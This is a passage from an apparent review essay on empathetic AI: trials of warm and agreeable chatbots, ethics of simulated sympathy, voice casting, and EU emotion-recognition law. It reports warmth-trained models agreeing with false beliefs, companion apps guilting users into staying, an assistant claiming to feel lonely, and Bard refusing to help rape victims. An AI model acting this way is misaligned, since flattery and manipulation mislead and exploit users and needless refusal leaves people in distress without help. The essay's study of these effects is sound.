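A larger trial by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute varied how much a text model behaved like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions. The warmest joked, expressed emotion and claimed to have had its own experiences, while the coldest was formal and avoided any relationship. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version and to either personal or political topics. Participants had short conversations with the model every weekday for four weeks.

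After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment, however, increased. People using the warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future.

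The warm versions of the AI made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). People assigned to personal topics had slightly worse emotional health at the end than people assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal-topics group did about as well as a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, so the personal conversations may have failed to provide a benefit rather than caused harm. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the month-long and single-conversation studies.

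Kirk and colleagues found that 23 percent of participants showed a pattern known from research on addiction, in which people want something more while liking it less. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also personal.

This is an early sign of dependence at most. Wanting was measured by how sad participants felt when conversations ended, and this sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Someone can be sad to see a pleasant routine end without being dependent on it.

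Attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, about halfway between the model's default and its warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they became friendlier over that period. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the default to the level where attachment peaked, so making models somewhat warmer may increase attachment without improving anyone's well-being.

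### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also study people who already use AI by having them stop. In a November study, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned participants to stop for either two weeks or one day, and a browser extension blocked the main services.

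Loneliness fell further in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met more people in person and reported more social support. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. The two groups did not differ significantly in emotional state or general well-being.

For 84 percent of these people, the most frequent use of ChatGPT was productivity, and only 3.2 percent of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues, so even an assistant that never offers sympathy could reduce contact with other people. If the older man asks a voice assistant instead of his daughter to explain his treatment, he may get a better explanation, but she won't find out that he is frightened.

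The effects are small, and participants knew which group they were in. People who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more connected and so reported less loneliness. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26 percent) than the two-week group (14 percent). People who had held an account for longer benefited more from stopping, but the amount of time people usually spent with AI made no difference. The lack of a difference by usage time does not fit the simple explanation that each extra hour of use adds loneliness.

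*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through less interaction with people. Prediction alone can't establish that the companionship came first.

### Evidence that it helps

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, both right after a conversation and over a week. It helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) attributes this result to De Freitas and colleagues and adds that feeling heard helped explain the relief.

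*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes another, longer study in which texting every day with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. But the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The paper also reports a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion app improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not get it.

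The effects may depend on a system's purpose. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) cites a national randomized trial in which a chatbot that experts had tuned for mental health reduced depression, anxiety and the risk of eating disorders. The paper argues that AI can support people as a limited tool alongside human care, but that users should not come to treat it as their main relationship. The trials by Fang and Kirk found no benefit, but they tested general-purpose models with no program of treatment, so they don't contradict the national trial.

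### Appeals to stay

A companion app earns more when people keep using it, which gives its maker a reason to make leaving difficult. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps. More than a third of the apps' replies used tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting after they had said goodbye, mainly out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The study used text, and a hurt tone of voice could add to the pressure because people are used to responding to it.

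People may feel some duty to an AI even without such tactics. At the end of the month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 percent did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 percent felt worse afterward, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent for the other versions. A considerate assistant therefore shouldn't respond indifferently to a farewell. It can say "Good night, I hope tomorrow goes well" without asking why the user is leaving so soon.

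### When warmth costs accuracy

Someone who talks to an assistant often may also rely on it for facts. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warmer manner makes a model less reliable. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five text models from 2024 (Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten replies.

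The tests used four sets of questions with checkable answers. The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of them wrong, depending on the set. After the warmth training, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. With an increase of this size, a model that had originally got 20 of 100 medical questions wrong would get about 29 wrong.

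The researchers also added statements to the questions, such as that the user felt sad or believed a wrong answer. This table gives the average difference in error rate between the warm and original models:

| Content of the message | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
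| Question with a false belief | 11 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last row comes from a separate comparison, in which the difference for questions alone was 6.8 points. The abstract gives an increase in errors of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase for questions alone was 7.4 points. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees that the Earth is flat.

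Further tests suggest that the warmth itself caused the errors. Training on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style left accuracy about the same or improved it. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. Instructing the models to be warm, without any training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

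Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the human habit of softening the truth to spare someone's feelings. The text that models learn from may associate kind language with agreement. If so, training them to be kinder could also make them agree more.

The result matters for empathetic voice AI because developers use similar methods to train it. Dindar and colleagues trained Sympatheia on caring replies, and EchoChat's reward favors supportive content and a fitting tone. Neither system was part of this study, and large companies may use more elaborate training that avoids the problem. But a voice system can detect sadness that the user never puts into words. If a sob affected a warm model the way a written statement of sadness did, the people who most needed a correction would be less likely to get one.

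Suppose the older man says through tears, "I feel fine, so I don't think I need the treatment." A warm model might agree because agreement sounds kind. It could instead say, "I can hear how hard this is. But some serious illnesses cause no symptoms at first, so please talk to your doctor before you decide." Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on examples of such warm but honest disagreement, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They consider it an open question whether either approach would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

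### Agreement and the people nearby

Friends and relatives can correct bad advice if the user still talks to them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied whether an agreeable chatbot changes how people feel about those conversations. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 text conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, many involving a questionable decision, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

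Over the three weeks, users of the agreeable version rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. They spent about as much time with other people. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, which partly explained their lower satisfaction. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with the agreeable version made people expect that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them.

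The difference in satisfaction is small, and the study did not find that people withdrew from others. But if a company let users pick an assistant's personality, many would probably pick the agreeable one. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice.

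### Who is most exposed

Lonelier people seem likely to use these systems more emotionally. In the trial with voice, participants who were lonelier at the start showed more signs of emotion in their conversations. But loneliness does not always make the effects stronger. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with weaker social networks were no more affected by the agreeable AI than others. A company that protected only its lonely users could miss many of the people affected.

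People in distress face more direct risks. Warmth training reduced the models' accuracy more when users expressed sadness, and Maurich Novelli and colleagues warn that a chatbot may fail to distinguish a figure of speech from a real crisis. They also report cases of worsening symptoms, self-harm and suicidal acts among people who used chatbots for support. Such cases can't show how often harm occurs or whether the chatbot caused it. Trials with a few thousand volunteers from the general public are unlikely to include many people in crisis, so the small average effects in those trials are weak evidence of how chatbots affect this group.

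About 12 percent of US teenagers turn to chatbots for personal support, according to surveys that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, but there is very little evidence of how such use affects children. A child who is still learning how friendships work may be more affected by an endlessly patient voice than an adult would be, but the trials of friendly and agreeable models can't test this because they recruited only adults.

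Developers are also building such systems for patients. *Artificial Empathy in Therapy and Healthcare* (Jia, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reviews rehabilitation games, social robots and virtual agents. Most of the game and robot studies in its tables had fewer than 25 participants, and many relied on questionnaires about the experience. In one study, 20 heart patients were less likely to drop out of rehabilitation when a robot encouraged them and monitored their progress. Because the robot did both, the study can't show how much the encouragement mattered.

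## Ethical arguments about simulated empathy

Suppose the older man talks to a voice assistant every evening for a month and ends up no lonelier, no more dependent and no worse informed. People could still object that nobody cared about him, that the sympathetic voice misled him, or that it gave his family and his hospital an excuse to do less. They could also ask whether an equally frightened woman would have received the same comfort. More trials alone can't settle these objections, because each combines factual claims with claims about what matters.

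### Whether sympathy without feeling is empty

Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, tried to explain why people like sympathetic words from AI until they learn where the words came from. Two philosophers at Lund University, Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote and answer her two explanations. Together these give roughly the following argument:

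1. Empathy is valuable because someone shares a person's feelings and spends limited time and energy on that person.
2. An AI system shares no feelings, and comforting one more user costs it almost nothing.
3. AI therefore can't provide what makes empathy valuable, however good its words are.

Effort matters because it is evidence that someone chose to empathize. In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry (2026) adds that people value empathy as a sign of how someone will behave in future. A man whose neighbor sits with him for an hour has some reason to expect a lift to the hospital next week, while the assistant's kindness gives him reason to expect only more kind words.

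Perry has not settled which feature of human empathy makes it valuable. According to The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), she raised several possibilities in a talk, including the physical experience of another person's pain, people's limited capacity for care and the reciprocity of human relationships. Limited capacity can't be enough, because nobody would think an assistant had become more caring if a company let it comfort only three people a day. The limit seems to matter only when someone chooses whom to care for.

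Tagesson and Stenseke reply that the value of empathy can't depend entirely on what the recipient thinks of it. A parent's empathy is good for a child who doubts it, and therapy doesn't become worthless because some people distrust psychologists. So the experiments on AI labels aren't enough to show that machine sympathy has no value. But their argument doesn't show that sympathy without feeling is valuable, since the parent in the example really does care.

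Tagesson and Stenseke also point out that attitudes change. In one experiment they cite, participants who were led to believe that an AI had a caring motive found it more empathetic than others did. But persuading people that a machine cares doesn't make it care. On effort, they cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and, for example, more likely to hug a member of another group. They doubt that anyone would value such a hug less after learning the reason for it. That is plausible, though the person still chose to give the hug.

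One bold suggestion is an assistant tuned to a single user, which would treat that user as more important than anyone else. This would address the complaint that a chatbot responds with the same warmth to everybody. However, a company could run a million such assistants and could have made any of them just as devoted to someone else.

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, ask whether AI's expressions of empathy help people, leaving aside whether AI can have empathy. They argue that it could be a real gain if more people felt heard and cared for. *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* proposes defining empathy by the functions it serves in a relationship, so a machine might perform some of them without feeling anything. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) similarly argues that different uses call for different capacities. A hospital phone line that sorts calls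 by urgency may only need to recognize fear, but a companion that claims to share a user's grief would need to feel grief itself.

People could agree on the facts and still disagree about much of this. Suppose the man's daughter phones every evening, feels nothing and reads kind sentences from a script. If he never finds out, the calls feel the same to him as they would if she meant what she said. The emptiness argument will persuade people who think he is still missing something important. Those who think only his experience counts will want to know whether the calls help him.

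### Whether a sympathetic tone deceives

The MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle objects to chatbots that use the word "I". In an interview with Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, she called it their original sin, because there is nobody behind the word who cares about the user. Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, reports how Turkle distinguishes this from giving a car a name. The car's owner projects a personality onto it, whereas the chatbot's maker has built the pretense into the product. Applied to a voice, the argument is:

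1. A system that says "I'm so sorry" in a soft, sad voice presents itself as feeling sorrow.
2. Its maker has no good reason to think that it feels any.
3. It is deceptive to give people an impression that one has no good reason to believe.
4. The maker is therefore deceiving its users.

A tone of voice is not strictly an assertion. The man can answer "That's not true" to a sentence, but not to a sigh. People can deceive without asserting anything, though, as a soccer player does by clutching an uninjured leg. What matters is the belief that a display produces, and some displays are much more likely than others to produce a false one:

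| What the assistant does | What it suggests about the assistant | Misleading if the system feels nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Says "That sounds frightening" in an even voice | Very little | No |
| Says "I'm so sorry" | Sorrow, or ordinary politeness | Only if the user takes it literally |
| Says the same words with a catch in the voice | That the news has moved it | Probably, unless the user sees it as a performance |
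| Says "I get lonely too" | A feeling of its own | Yes |

Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy?*, prefer to say that machines "display" empathy, because "express" implies letting out something inside. They start from a definition of human empathy with three conditions: another person feels an emotion, the empathizer believes this, and the belief causes the empathizer to feel it too. In their version for machines, the last condition changes so that the machine only projects the feeling.

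A separate case is when a machine displays an emotion of its own and the user feels for it. When a user asked Google Assistant whether it felt lonely, it answered, "sometimes but I get through it." When a user said "I feel lonely", it replied that sharing this was a big step and offered to look up some tips. Both answers were hard-coded, but the second made no claim about the assistant's feelings. Designers can therefore write supportive replies without suggesting that the machine has feelings.

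Many defenders of empathic AI think disclosure solves the problem. Inzlicht and colleagues consider it dishonest and manipulative to use such systems without telling people, but they compare informed users to television viewers who become attached to a fictional character. The comparison only partly fits, because a user who tells an assistant about an illness is really ill, and the assistant may influence what the user does about it.

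A user may know that they are talking to software and still thank it, lower their voice when it sounds sad and feel rude hanging up. If asked whether the assistant was sad, they would say no. They have no false belief, so in the ordinary sense nobody has deceived them.

Ajeesh K. G. and Joseph (2025) would still see a problem. In *The compassion illusion*, they argue that people mistake a machine's recognition of an emotion for a shared emotion, and claim that the brain's social circuits can't distinguish software from a conscious being when the cues are convincing. The label experiments count against the strong form of this claim, since people value the same words less when they think a machine wrote them. But knowing the source may only weaken a person's response, and a company can exploit the response that remains.

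When a user knows the sympathy is simulated, a better test than deception is whether he would want the voice to keep affecting him if he were reminded at that moment that nobody was sad. He might want a gentle "good night" that helps him sleep, but not a hurt tone that keeps him on the line. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) draws a comparison with placebos. A patient who knowingly takes a sugar pill because it makes him feel better has not been defrauded. A survey could help show how many users hold false beliefs about their assistants, but whether it is wrong to move someone with a display he sees through is a question of values.

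A system's behavior can also conflict with its verbal disclosure that it is artificial. According to Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026), Emma, a video avatar that the company released on 9 November, never claims to be human. The announcement also lists "a little jump when she can't hold back how strongly she feels" among Emma's mannerisms. Ajeesh K. G. and Joseph want designers to disclose that a system is artificial and to avoid implying that it has feelings. Emma meets only the first condition.

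A soothing voice can also mislead the man about his own situation. Curry and Cercas Curry (2023), in *Computer says “No”*, argue that emotions guide how people understand the world and act in it, so software that soothes them without a real basis can do harm. If he is angry because his doctor missed the illness for a year, his anger may lead him to complain. If an assistant calmed him down, he might feel better but not complain, leaving the doctor's next patient no safer.

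### Whether machine comfort displaces human care

Turkle's other main argument concerns the people and institutions around the user:

1. Machine comfort is always available and asks for nothing in return.
2. People who get used to it will put less into human relationships, and institutions will spend less on human care.
3. Human care includes things that machine comfort can't replace.
4. Machine comfort can therefore leave people worse cared for, even if every conversation helps.

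She told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that people start to judge other people by what a chatbot can deliver. In KUOW's *If a bot relationship FEELS real, should we care that it's not?*, she says that empathy comes from vulnerability, which people avoid when they seek a companion that makes no demands. She also makes a political objection in the interview with Laine Perfas, that society is cutting funds for therapy and social work while technology companies offer artificial therapists to fill the gap.

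These predictions need different evidence. The trials on dependence, which found at most small average effects over a few weeks, mainly concern users. Machine comfort could also affect the man's daughter, who may call less often if she thinks he already has someone to talk to. *Go Cry to Gpt* (Shastry and Gray, 2026) reports four experiments on this kind of offloading. People who saw AI as capable of empathy were more willing to leave comforting to ChatGPT. When AI was portrayed this way, people also intended to help less, asked fewer empathic questions and spent less time comforting others.

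The summary of the experiments gives no effect sizes, and a brief task can't show how a daughter will treat her father over a year. But the finding supports a worry that even defenders of empathic AI share. Inzlicht and colleagues suggest that people who outsource empathy may get worse at it, much as heavy GPS use may weaken a driver's sense of direction.

Defenders reply that many people have little human comfort to lose. Someone awake at three in the morning may have only the assistant to talk to. Human empathy also has well-known limits. People tire of it, avoid it with strangers and favor their own ethnic, racial or religious group. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* reports that at least a third of general practitioners worldwide experience burnout, which makes empathy hard to sustain.

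The same article also blames working conditions, including paperwork and electronic records that take up about a third of doctors' time. The shortage of human care is therefore partly a result of policy. The man needs help tonight, before any policy could change, and the assistant may be the best option he has. But a health minister planning next year's budget can act on the shortage, and a cheap assistant makes it easier to leave nursing jobs unfilled. The assistant could help the man and still make the shortage worse, so the fact that he has nobody else does not answer Turkle's complaint about the minister.

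Later evidence also weakens the claim that machines are more impartial than people. Inzlicht and colleagues based the claim on their own prompts to ChatGPT, whose expressions of empathy were equal across groups and did not decline over time. Studies by Malik, Goel and their colleagues have since found that models' sympathy varied with the culture or identity a user mentioned. A model doesn't tire or belong to an ethnic group, but it can learn people's biases from its training data.

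Some researchers, including Landes and Everett in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, favor using AI to strengthen human care. Tagesson and Stenseke cite a study of online peer support in which people working with an AI produced more empathic conversations than people working alone, although recipients may value such help less if they suspect that AI edited it. Ajeesh K. G. and Joseph suggest that a chatbot should comfort the user and then ask whether they want to talk to a friend or a counselor. That question suits users with friends or family but could hurt someone who has nobody.

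Short trials can't answer the factual question of how much displacement will happen over several years. In the meantime, people disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Inzlicht and Cameron, in *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, call themselves cautious optimists and want the evidence to get a fair hearing before anyone raises the alarm. Someone with Turkle's worries might want evidence of safety first, because a town that closes its counseling service can't easily reopen it.

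### Why "equal empathy" is ambiguous

If a system gives women and men different amounts of comfort, that gap can justify opposite complaints. If comfort is good for people, the system distributes a benefit unequally. If comfort manipulates people, the system harms the group that receives more of it.

Suppose an assistant comforts 80 of every 100 distressed women and 60 of every 100 equally distressed men. Its comfort makes 30 percent of those people feel better and leads 5 percent to see less of their friends. The women then get more of both the benefit and the harm, since 24 women and 18 men feel better, while 4 women and 3 men see less of their friends.

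A trial could measure those percentages, but whether relief for six more women is worth one more woman's withdrawal is a moral judgment. The remedy depends on that judgment too. Someone who sees comfort mainly as a benefit would raise the men's rate to 80, and someone who sees it mainly as manipulation would lower the women's to 60. If warmth also reduces accuracy, as Ibrahim and colleagues found, the group that received more warmth might also receive more wrong answers.

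Sympathy can also be equal in amount but unequal in quality. An assistant could say "I'm so sorry" equally often to men and women, but say it to women when they are sad and to men more or less at random, and counting the phrases would not reveal the difference.

Equal sympathy for users also does not require equal approval of their views. Cuadra and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts from users with 65 different identities, including some tied to hateful ideologies. The models displayed as much empathy for homophobic users as for gay ones. A homophobic man with cancer may be as frightened as anyone else, and there is a good case for comforting him. But the team also found that models could be encouraging about the hateful identity itself, which is much harder to defend.

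Some inequalities in how chatbots respond to people are unfair whether or not machine comfort is good for them. Cuadra and colleagues describe Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in the United States in 2019. Zo responded with sympathy to "I get bullied sometimes". When the user added that they were bullied for being Muslim, it replied, "so I really have no interest in chatting about religion", although it would discuss Christianity. In the team's own tests, Google's Bard refused to help in all five of its replies to "I was raped", but offered resources to users who reported abuse or depression.

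Someone who considers all machine sympathy manipulative can still object when a rape victim gets no helpline number. A company can therefore require equal information and protection for every group without first deciding how much warmth is good for people.

### The gender and ethnicity of the machine's own voice

Companies also have to decide whose voice a caring machine should have. If the patient, obliging voices people hear every day are female, users may come to expect patience and obedience from women. Google Assistant and Amazon's Alexa had female voices by default, and Apple's Siri once answered a sexual insult with "I'd blush if I could". When Cuadra and colleagues tried such insults on newer text models, most of the models condemned the insults, but the companion apps Replika and Character.ai flirted more often.

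Designers may choose a woman's voice because they think it conveys empathy better, which was partly why Sanjeewa and colleagues used only female voices. Listeners may hear more care in a woman's voice, but perhaps only because they expect to, and a company that follows their preference will strengthen that expectation.

Ross, Markl and colleagues (2026), in *The Sound of Silencing*, tested which voices ElevenLabs' popular commercial generator produces when the prompt doesn't specify a gender or race. They requested "a voice that sounds" followed by one of ten adjectives, and generated three voices for each adjective. Sixty listeners in the United States and Canada each heard ten clips, about a second long, and described the speakers.

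Listeners mostly heard 26 of the 30 voices as male, including all 15 that the team had requested with words such as "competent" and "professional". The four they mostly heard as female were all three "kind" voices and one "friendly" one. This only weakly supports the idea that caring voices sound female, because the "warm", "considerate" and "polite" voices all came across as male. With only three voices per adjective, the result for "kind" may also be a quirk of that word. For 28 of the 30 voices, more than half the listeners heard the speaker as white, although most of the listeners were white.

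If white voices are the default, casting a Black performer adds some variety, but the company may still face criticism. The face and voice of Emma, Nuance Labs' AI avatar, come from Courtney Goffney, a Black actress and dancer. *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral* (Skinner, 2026) reports that Goffney won the role in an audition and licensed her likeness. A week after the release, *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* (Hill, 2026) reported on the backlash. Digital blackface is when people who are not Black use Black people's images, voices or mannerisms online.

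In *Emma AI and Digital Blackface*, Jalloh (2026) accepts that Goffney consented and was paid, but asks who decided that a Black woman should be the face of a product that listens. She argues that outsiders can't audit a company's hiring, so they draw conclusions from its silence.

The comic *Off Script* (Taylor, 2026) describes a similar dispute over Liv, a persona that Meta presented as a Black woman. When the columnist Karen Attiah asked about its creators, Liv described a team of 12 that included 10 white men. This answer is poor evidence about Meta, because a chatbot can invent facts about its makers. But if a company won't explain who designed a persona, the public has little better evidence.

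The objection to Emma could apply even if no one wronged Goffney. If people already expect Black women to look after others, a tireless listener with a Black woman's face could strengthen that expectation, and one performer can't consent on behalf of everyone it affects. On the other hand, if companies avoided such criticism by casting only white performers, Black actors would lose work and empathetic AIs would all sound much alike. Emma is also less submissive than the objection suggests, because Nuance Labs designed it to disagree with users, and Goffney told Skinner that she likes how it pushes back against rude comments.

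Nuance Labs could answer the factual question by explaining who chose the performer and why. People could still disagree about whether Emma is welcome representation or an old role in a new form, and Black women may disagree about it among themselves.

Letting users choose from several voices avoids a single default, but the company must still decide how to describe each one. Ross and colleagues argue that no acoustic feature makes a voice inherently professional, and probably none makes a voice inherently caring either. An app could list its voices by name alone and let users find out which one they would like to hear after bad news.

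## Consent, profiling and the law on reading emotion from voices

When the older man tells a voice assistant about his results, his voice may reveal that he is frightened, roughly how old he is, where he grew up and perhaps that he is ill. He could leave all of this out of a typed message, but he can't easily keep it out of his voice, and listeners may even hear him trying to hide his fear. Agreeing to talk to an assistant is therefore different from agreeing to everything that software could infer from the recording.

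### One reply, a stored label or a profile

A voice assistant is least intrusive when it uses a vocal cue for only one reply, such as slowing down when it detects a shaky voice, and stores nothing. People who choose a product sold as empathetic probably expect this. Storing a label such as "sad, 9:14 p.m." with the transcript is more intrusive, because employees, hackers or a court could later see it. Profiling begins when the company uses such labels to evaluate the user or predict something about them, for instance that they are depressed or would accept an expensive insurance offer.

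Storage also makes errors more costly. Suppose a system wrongly detects sadness in 5 percent of recordings of men who aren't sad. If errors on different evenings are independent, a contented man who talks to it on 30 evenings has a 79 percent chance of at least one false label:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

If a system mislabels the speaker's emotion in 12 percent of conversations and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false label in a month of nightly conversations is 98 percent. In practice, errors will cluster, so a man with a naturally flat voice might get a false label almost every night. Each one leads to an unnecessary "I'm sorry" in conversation, but a month of them in a profile could look like depression.

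A user might welcome a gentler reply but refuse to be profiled, so a single request to "process voice data" can't establish what they have agreed to. The microphone may also pick up other people who have agreed to nothing, such as a user's daughter, and a child may not understand the request. Someone in tears can't be expected to read a privacy notice, so a company should ask for consent before the first conversation. Storage and profiling should be off unless the user turns them on.

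### Limits that developers set

OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o, its 2024 voice model, separated guesses that a recording could support from guesses that it couldn't. OpenAI called the second kind ungrounded inference, and Willison (2024), in *8th August 2024*, gives guessing a speaker's intelligence as an example. According to *论文专题讲解:GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a Chinese-language guide to the model's safety report, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to make such guesses or identify people by voice. The model could comment on an accent, but only in hedged language. The *GPT-4o System Card* lists ungrounded inference among the subjects that red teamers, who try to provoke bad behavior, explored before release.

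These rules govern what a model's output reveals about a speaker, but a trait can still affect an answer when the model refuses to name it. OpenAI's 2026 tests of GPT-Live, which covered child-coded voices and emotional reliance, were more about how a model treats its users.

Researchers at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, restricted the training data instead. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AURAL*, describe a method from October for making speech language models reason faster. They trained the models on 683,000 recordings, each paired with a short written chain of reasoning. For emotional conversations, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote down what was audible, what the speaker needed and how to reply. For example, a shaky voice with long pauses was a reason to reassure the speaker before giving advice.

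The written reasoning may describe how a voice sounds but not who the speaker is. It may mention perceived age, gender or accent only as an impression of the sound, and only when that matters for the reply, such as using simpler words for someone who sounds like a child. The team excluded inferences about stable personality, illness and social status. Excluding illness means the reasoning can't flag slurred speech as a possible sign of a stroke, but it also keeps the model from learning to diagnose people because they sound hoarse.

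The finished model, however, reasons mostly in internal numerical states instead of words. A later stage of training rewards good answers and short reasoning but does not penalize guesses about personality. The training keeps the internal states close enough to language that an auditor could partly decode them, which would be necessary to find out whether the excluded inferences had returned.

The recordings also raise a consent problem. About 75,000 came from public videos, podcasts, films and speech datasets. The team chose them from 1.69 million candidates because the speaker's delivery changed what a good reply would be, so the selection favored moments when a voice revealed something about the speaker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the speakers did not consent to this use and treat that as a reason to limit release. Limiting release protects the speakers from wider circulation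 of their voices, but it doesn't let them decide whether their voices are used.

### What counts as emotion recognition in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on this subject. It defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, including data extracted from a voice. EU data protection law counts such data as biometric only if it can uniquely identify someone. The AI Act doesn't have this condition, so a system can fall under its definition without identifying the speaker.

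The most detailed official interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that the guidelines are not binding but will probably become a benchmark for regulators. The Commission published the draft in May, and European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* expects the final version by the end of 2026. Applied to voice assistants, the draft gives roughly these results:

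| What the system does | Emotion recognition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whispers when the user whispers | No | Whispering is a readily apparent feature of the voice, and the system infers no feeling from it |
| Slows down for a user who sounds tired | Probably not | Fatigue counts as a physical state |
| Infers sadness from a typed message | No | The content of typed text is not biometric data |
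| Labels a voice "sad" and replies gently | Yes | It infers an emotion from the voice |
| Replies gently to a sad voice without producing a label | Unsettled | It depends on the system's purpose and on what counts as inferring |

The last row describes many speech language models. The Commission interprets inference broadly, to include methods that learn from data how to detect emotions. This weakens an argument the models' makers could make, that the purpose is conversation and nobody, including the company, ever receives a reading of the user's mood. A system meant to help its user can also count as emotion recognition. One of the draft's examples is a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood and suggests ways to feel better, even if only the wearer sees the results.

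Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on what its provider writes in instructions and advertising. Hume's documentation describes answering sadness with sympathy, so it is hard to argue that its system falls outside the definition of an emotion recognition system. That argument is stronger for a general assistant that picked up a gentler tone as a by-product of training. The European Commission concludes only that some AI companions might meet the definition, if their makers intend them to read emotions from voice or video calls.

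This uncertainty gives companies a reason to avoid explicit emotion labels. A label such as "sad" makes a system easier to inspect and correct, but it also clearly brings the system under the rules. A company could omit the label, leave the same inference inside the model and argue that the rules don't apply.

### Age, gender and accent

The AI Act has a separate category for systems that use biometric data to sort people into groups. In the draft, age and gender are not sensitive characteristics, so a system that only estimates them is not high-risk on that ground. Inferring ethnic origin or health is high-risk, and the Act bans biometric sorting that infers an individual's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. A label such as "Nigerian accent" describes a sound, while "Nigerian" is closer to a claim about origin. *AURAL* similarly distinguishes how a voice sounds from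 who the speaker is.

Sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling. According to the European Commission, it depends on whether the system then evaluates or predicts something about the person. This matters because a provider can sometimes exempt a system on the high-risk list by documenting why it meets certain conditions and registering it, but not if the system profiles people.

Privacy rules can also make unfairness harder to find. To check whether a system misreads speakers of a particular ethnic origin, a company may need to record who belongs to that group. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets more companies process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission.

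### The ban, the duty to inform and the new dates

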